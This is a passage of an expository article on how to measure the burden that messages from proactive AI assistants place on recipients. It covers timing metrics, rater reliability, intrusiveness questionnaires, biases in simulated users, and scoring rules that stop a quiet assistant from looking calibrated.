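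A developer could correct the first model by adding 3 to all its estimates. Adding a constant would not fix the last model, which would have to learn which messages bother people more. Researchers therefore need to report both the signed error and a measure of ranking, such as a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one.

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FLUID*, encountered this difference in real ratings. They study assistants that watch through a wearable camera and talk someone through a task, such as making coffee. Using recordings of human instructors, they marked when there was a first sign that a comment might be needed, when there was enough evidence for it, and when it stopped being useful. A comment gets full credit if it comes when there is enough evidence, and less if it comes earlier or later.

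For an early comment, let u be how far back it falls toward the first sign, from 0 to 1. For a late one, let v be how far it falls toward the last useful moment. The credit is

1 − 0.7u² if early, and √cos(90° × v) if late.

If the evidence is sufficient at 14 seconds and the comment stops being useful at 24, a comment at 19 seconds gets a credit of 0.84. A linear penalty would give it 0.5.

To check the formula, three people rated how appropriate it would be to make each of 79 comments at six different times. The curved and linear penalties ranked the times almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.832 and 0.833, so the ranking alone gave no reason to prefer either. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the curved penalty differed from the ratings by an average of 0.182 and the linear one by 0.225.

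Zhao and colleagues also showed their raters each recording only up to the moment being judged. This avoided a weakness of PITCH, whose participants knew how their chats had ended. However, all three raters had co-written the paper and were judging comments addressed to someone else. They rated whether the timing was appropriate, which is related to burden but not the same.

The windows, which ran from the first sign to the last useful moment, predicted acceptable timing better overall than a fixed window around the moment when the instructor actually spoke. They scored 0.788 compared with 0.713, where 1 is perfect agreement. The improvement came from replies to something the user had said. For unprompted comments, the scores were 0.781 and 0.773, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

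### When recipients disagree

If three people rate the same reminder 2, 4 and 6, the best single estimate is 4, which is still wrong by an average of 1.33 points. A model that estimates each person's rating separately can do better, but only to the extent that each person rates consistently. Someone who rates a reminder 2 on Monday may rate an identical one 4 on Thursday for reasons no assistant could detect.

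An estimate's score should therefore be compared with the highest score the ratings allow. In the *FLUID* study, the reliability was 0.663 for a single rater and 0.855 for the average of all three. The square root of reliability is a rough upper limit on how well anything can correlate with the ratings, about 0.81 for one rater and 0.92 for the average. Across all the times together, the curved penalty's correlation with the average was 0.787, which should be judged against 0.92 rather than 1.

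In the proposed test, researchers could estimate the limit on a model's accuracy by sending some people near-identical messages in similar circumstances and measuring how much each person's ratings vary. A model with an average error of 1 point has little room to improve if the same person's ratings vary by almost as much.

### How to get the rating

Asking about a message a few minutes after it arrives gets the freshest answer, but the question is another interruption, and an irritated recipient may blame the message for annoyance that the question caused. People are also probably least likely to answer when they are busiest. Suppose half of the messages have a true burden of 2 and half have a true burden of 6, and people answer 80 percent of the questions about the first group and 20 percent about the second. The average answer is 2.8, while the true average is 4. A model that learned to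 match the answers would seem calibrated but would underestimate the average burden by 1.2 points.

Researchers could randomize how often they ask people to rate messages, to see whether frequent questions change the ratings. In the evening, they could also show people a list of the day's messages and ask about the unrated ones. Using only the evening list would avoid interrupting anyone, but people may have forgotten the mild messages by then, and one infuriating message can affect how they remember the rest.

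Asking people what they would pay to avoid an intervention makes them weigh it against something else. Horvitz and Apacible's participants never had to pay the prices they named, but researchers could give each participant some money, ask for the most they would pay to block the next message, and then draw a price at random. Anyone who had named at least that much would pay the random price, and the message would be blocked. Participants would then do best by answering honestly. Some people would still refuse on principle to pay to avoid being interrupted.

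Turning the feature off is a real decision that researchers can observe without asking users. But people do it occasionally at most, often after many bad messages, and it doesn't show which one was to blame. This measure also misses people who put up with the annoyance and people who can't turn the system off, such as many nurses, or an older person whose daughter controls the camera.

### Scales of intrusiveness

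Questionnaires are the most thoroughly tested option. In *Measuring the Intrusiveness of Advertisements*, Li, Edwards and Lee (2002) first tested 11 adjectives on 87 students who had seen a pop-up ad while reading a website. After a second study, with television and magazine ads, they kept seven: distracting, disturbing, forced, interfering, intrusive, invasive and obtrusive. People rate how much they agree that each adjective describes the ad, on a scale from 1 to 7.

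The seven answers were highly consistent with one another. Television commercials also scored higher than magazine ads, at 3.42 compared with 2.99, as the researchers expected from earlier research.

The researchers treated intrusiveness as the sense that an ad interferes with what a person is thinking about, and irritation as a feeling that may follow. The two were closely correlated (0.77 for pop-ups). The researchers also used screen recordings of 59 students to compare intrusiveness with behavior. It had a correlation of only 0.27 with how actively the students got rid of the ad, for example by closing it before it finished. The sample was small and the measure of behavior crude, so the real link may be stronger. Still, this is direct evidence that dismissals can be a poor substitute for asking people how intrusive an ad felt.

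A scale designed for ads doesn't cover everything that makes an AI assistant intrusive. It would probably register an interruption during a difficult paragraph. But none of its seven words describes feeling incompetent in front of colleagues, and only "invasive" comes close to privacy, so a camera that invades privacy without distracting anyone might get a low score.

Robotics researchers have written their own questions. In *Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits* (2026), people rated whether the robot had invaded their personal space, interrupted unnecessarily, respected their autonomy and intervened at inappropriate moments. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), a study with 32 volunteers, also used its own questions. Autonomy is a useful addition because losing control is part of the burden. But scores can't be compared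 across studies that ask different questions.

A seven-item questionnaire is also too long to answer after every message. Researchers could reasonably ask for a single rating after each message and give a longer questionnaire once a week, adding items on privacy, standing and control to the advertising scale. If the single ratings stayed low while the weekly scores rose, the researchers would know that the single ratings were missing something.

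### Simulated users

Having language models play the recipients would be much cheaper, and researchers could test thousands of badly timed messages without bothering anyone. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) overstates the case for simulated users when it states that, without them, "we cannot evaluate proactive assistants", since several research teams have tested such assistants on people.

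Simulated users seem to be too easygoing. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 customer service tasks that researchers normally run with simulated customers. The people then rated the service, including the number of questions and the effort of answering them. The 31 simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration. GPT-5.1 overestimated the agent's overall score by 18 percent of the rating scale. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

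*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) also reports that people expressed frustration or hostility in 3.2 percent of their remarks to an assistant, while simulated users did so in 0.1 percent of theirs. The human figure comes from only about five remarks out of 154, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

If simulated users also react too positively to interruptions, a developer who relies on them will underestimate the burden. A fixed correction might not solve this, because the direction of the error can vary. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, compared with tests with people in the United States. Simulators may also understate how much people differ. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a finding by Chen (2026) that differences between groups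 are smaller among simulated customers than among real ones.

Training can make simulators more realistic. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that ratings from trained simulators correlated better with people's ratings than those from models that were only told to act as users. The comparison used 909 conversations about math tutoring and document writing from *SimulatorArena* (2025). But simulated ratings can correlate well with people's ratings and still be consistently too high or too low. *SimulatorArena* also standardized people's ratings to reduce bias between raters. That is sensible for comparing assistants, but in a test of burden it could erase the difference between someone who minds most messages and someone who hardly minds any.

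Simulated users can still help train an assistant before real people use it. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant on a simulated population and then adapted it to individuals using their feedback. The 34 participants in their study more often preferred the adapted assistant's responses, and their satisfaction and trust grew over several sessions. Xuan and colleagues present the simulated data as a starting point rather than a replacement for data from real users.

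Trials with people can also show what a simulation left out. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that people answered fewer questions from an assistant after it had been trained with simulated users, which the simulation's rule for impatience was not designed to capture. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough, and propose adding this to future simulations.

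Developers could put the simulator through the proposed test. It would rate the same messages as real recipients, without seeing their answers. The researchers would then check whether it ranked the messages in the same order as the recipients did, and whether its ratings were close to theirs. A simulator that passed could replace people when developers compare similar messages, but developers would have to test it again before using it for a new kind of intervention.

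### Calibrated or merely quiet

An assistant can score well on some measures by hardly ever speaking. *Omni-Life* (2026) tests assistants that watch and listen during everyday activities. One model, Gander, was correctly silent 99.09 percent of the time, but it caught only 1.08 percent of the occasions that called for help.

*Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026) describes a competition on assistants for wearable cameras. The competition's scoring rule prevents an assistant from winning by never speaking. It scores interrupting and staying silent separately, then takes the square root of the product of the two scores. Suppose an assistant should speak at 10 moments out of 100. An assistant that never speaks is right 90 percent of the time, and so is one that speaks at five of the right moments and five wrong ones. The rule gives the first a score of 0 and the second about 0.69.

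A talkative assistant can also score well on a one-sided measure. Zhao and colleagues tried a version of their assistant that had more freedom to decide when to speak, and it made about 15 unprompted comments a minute. It delivered more of the necessary comments on time than the standard version did, but over 60 percent of its comments repeated earlier ones word for word.

These scores show whether an assistant speaks at the right times, but not whether it knows how its messages feel. The proposed test can, because the model has to give an estimate even when it would rather stay silent, and chance sends some of those messages anyway. Suppose that four kinds of message have an average rating of 2, 3, 5 and 6, and that each is worth sending if its burden is below 4:

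| | Estimates | Messages it would send | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 2, 3, 5, 6 | The two mild kinds | 0 |
| Quiet model | 6, 6, 6, 6 | None | +2 |

Both models avoid the two bad kinds of message, and the quiet one would get fewer complaints. The models differ on the mild messages that the quiet one would have withheld. When those messages are sent at random, recipients rate them 2 and 3 instead of 6.

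To count as calibrated, a model should pass with people and weeks left out of its training. Messages it estimates at 2 should get ratings that average close to 2, and so on up the scale. This should hold for each main kind of message, and for people who mind a lot as well as those who mind little. Half a point would be a reasonable tolerance, though any figure is somewhat arbitrary. The model should also rank one person's messages more accurately than a simple rule that gives each kind of message its usual rating.

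A model could pass all of this and still say almost nothing, but its estimates of burden would not be the reason.
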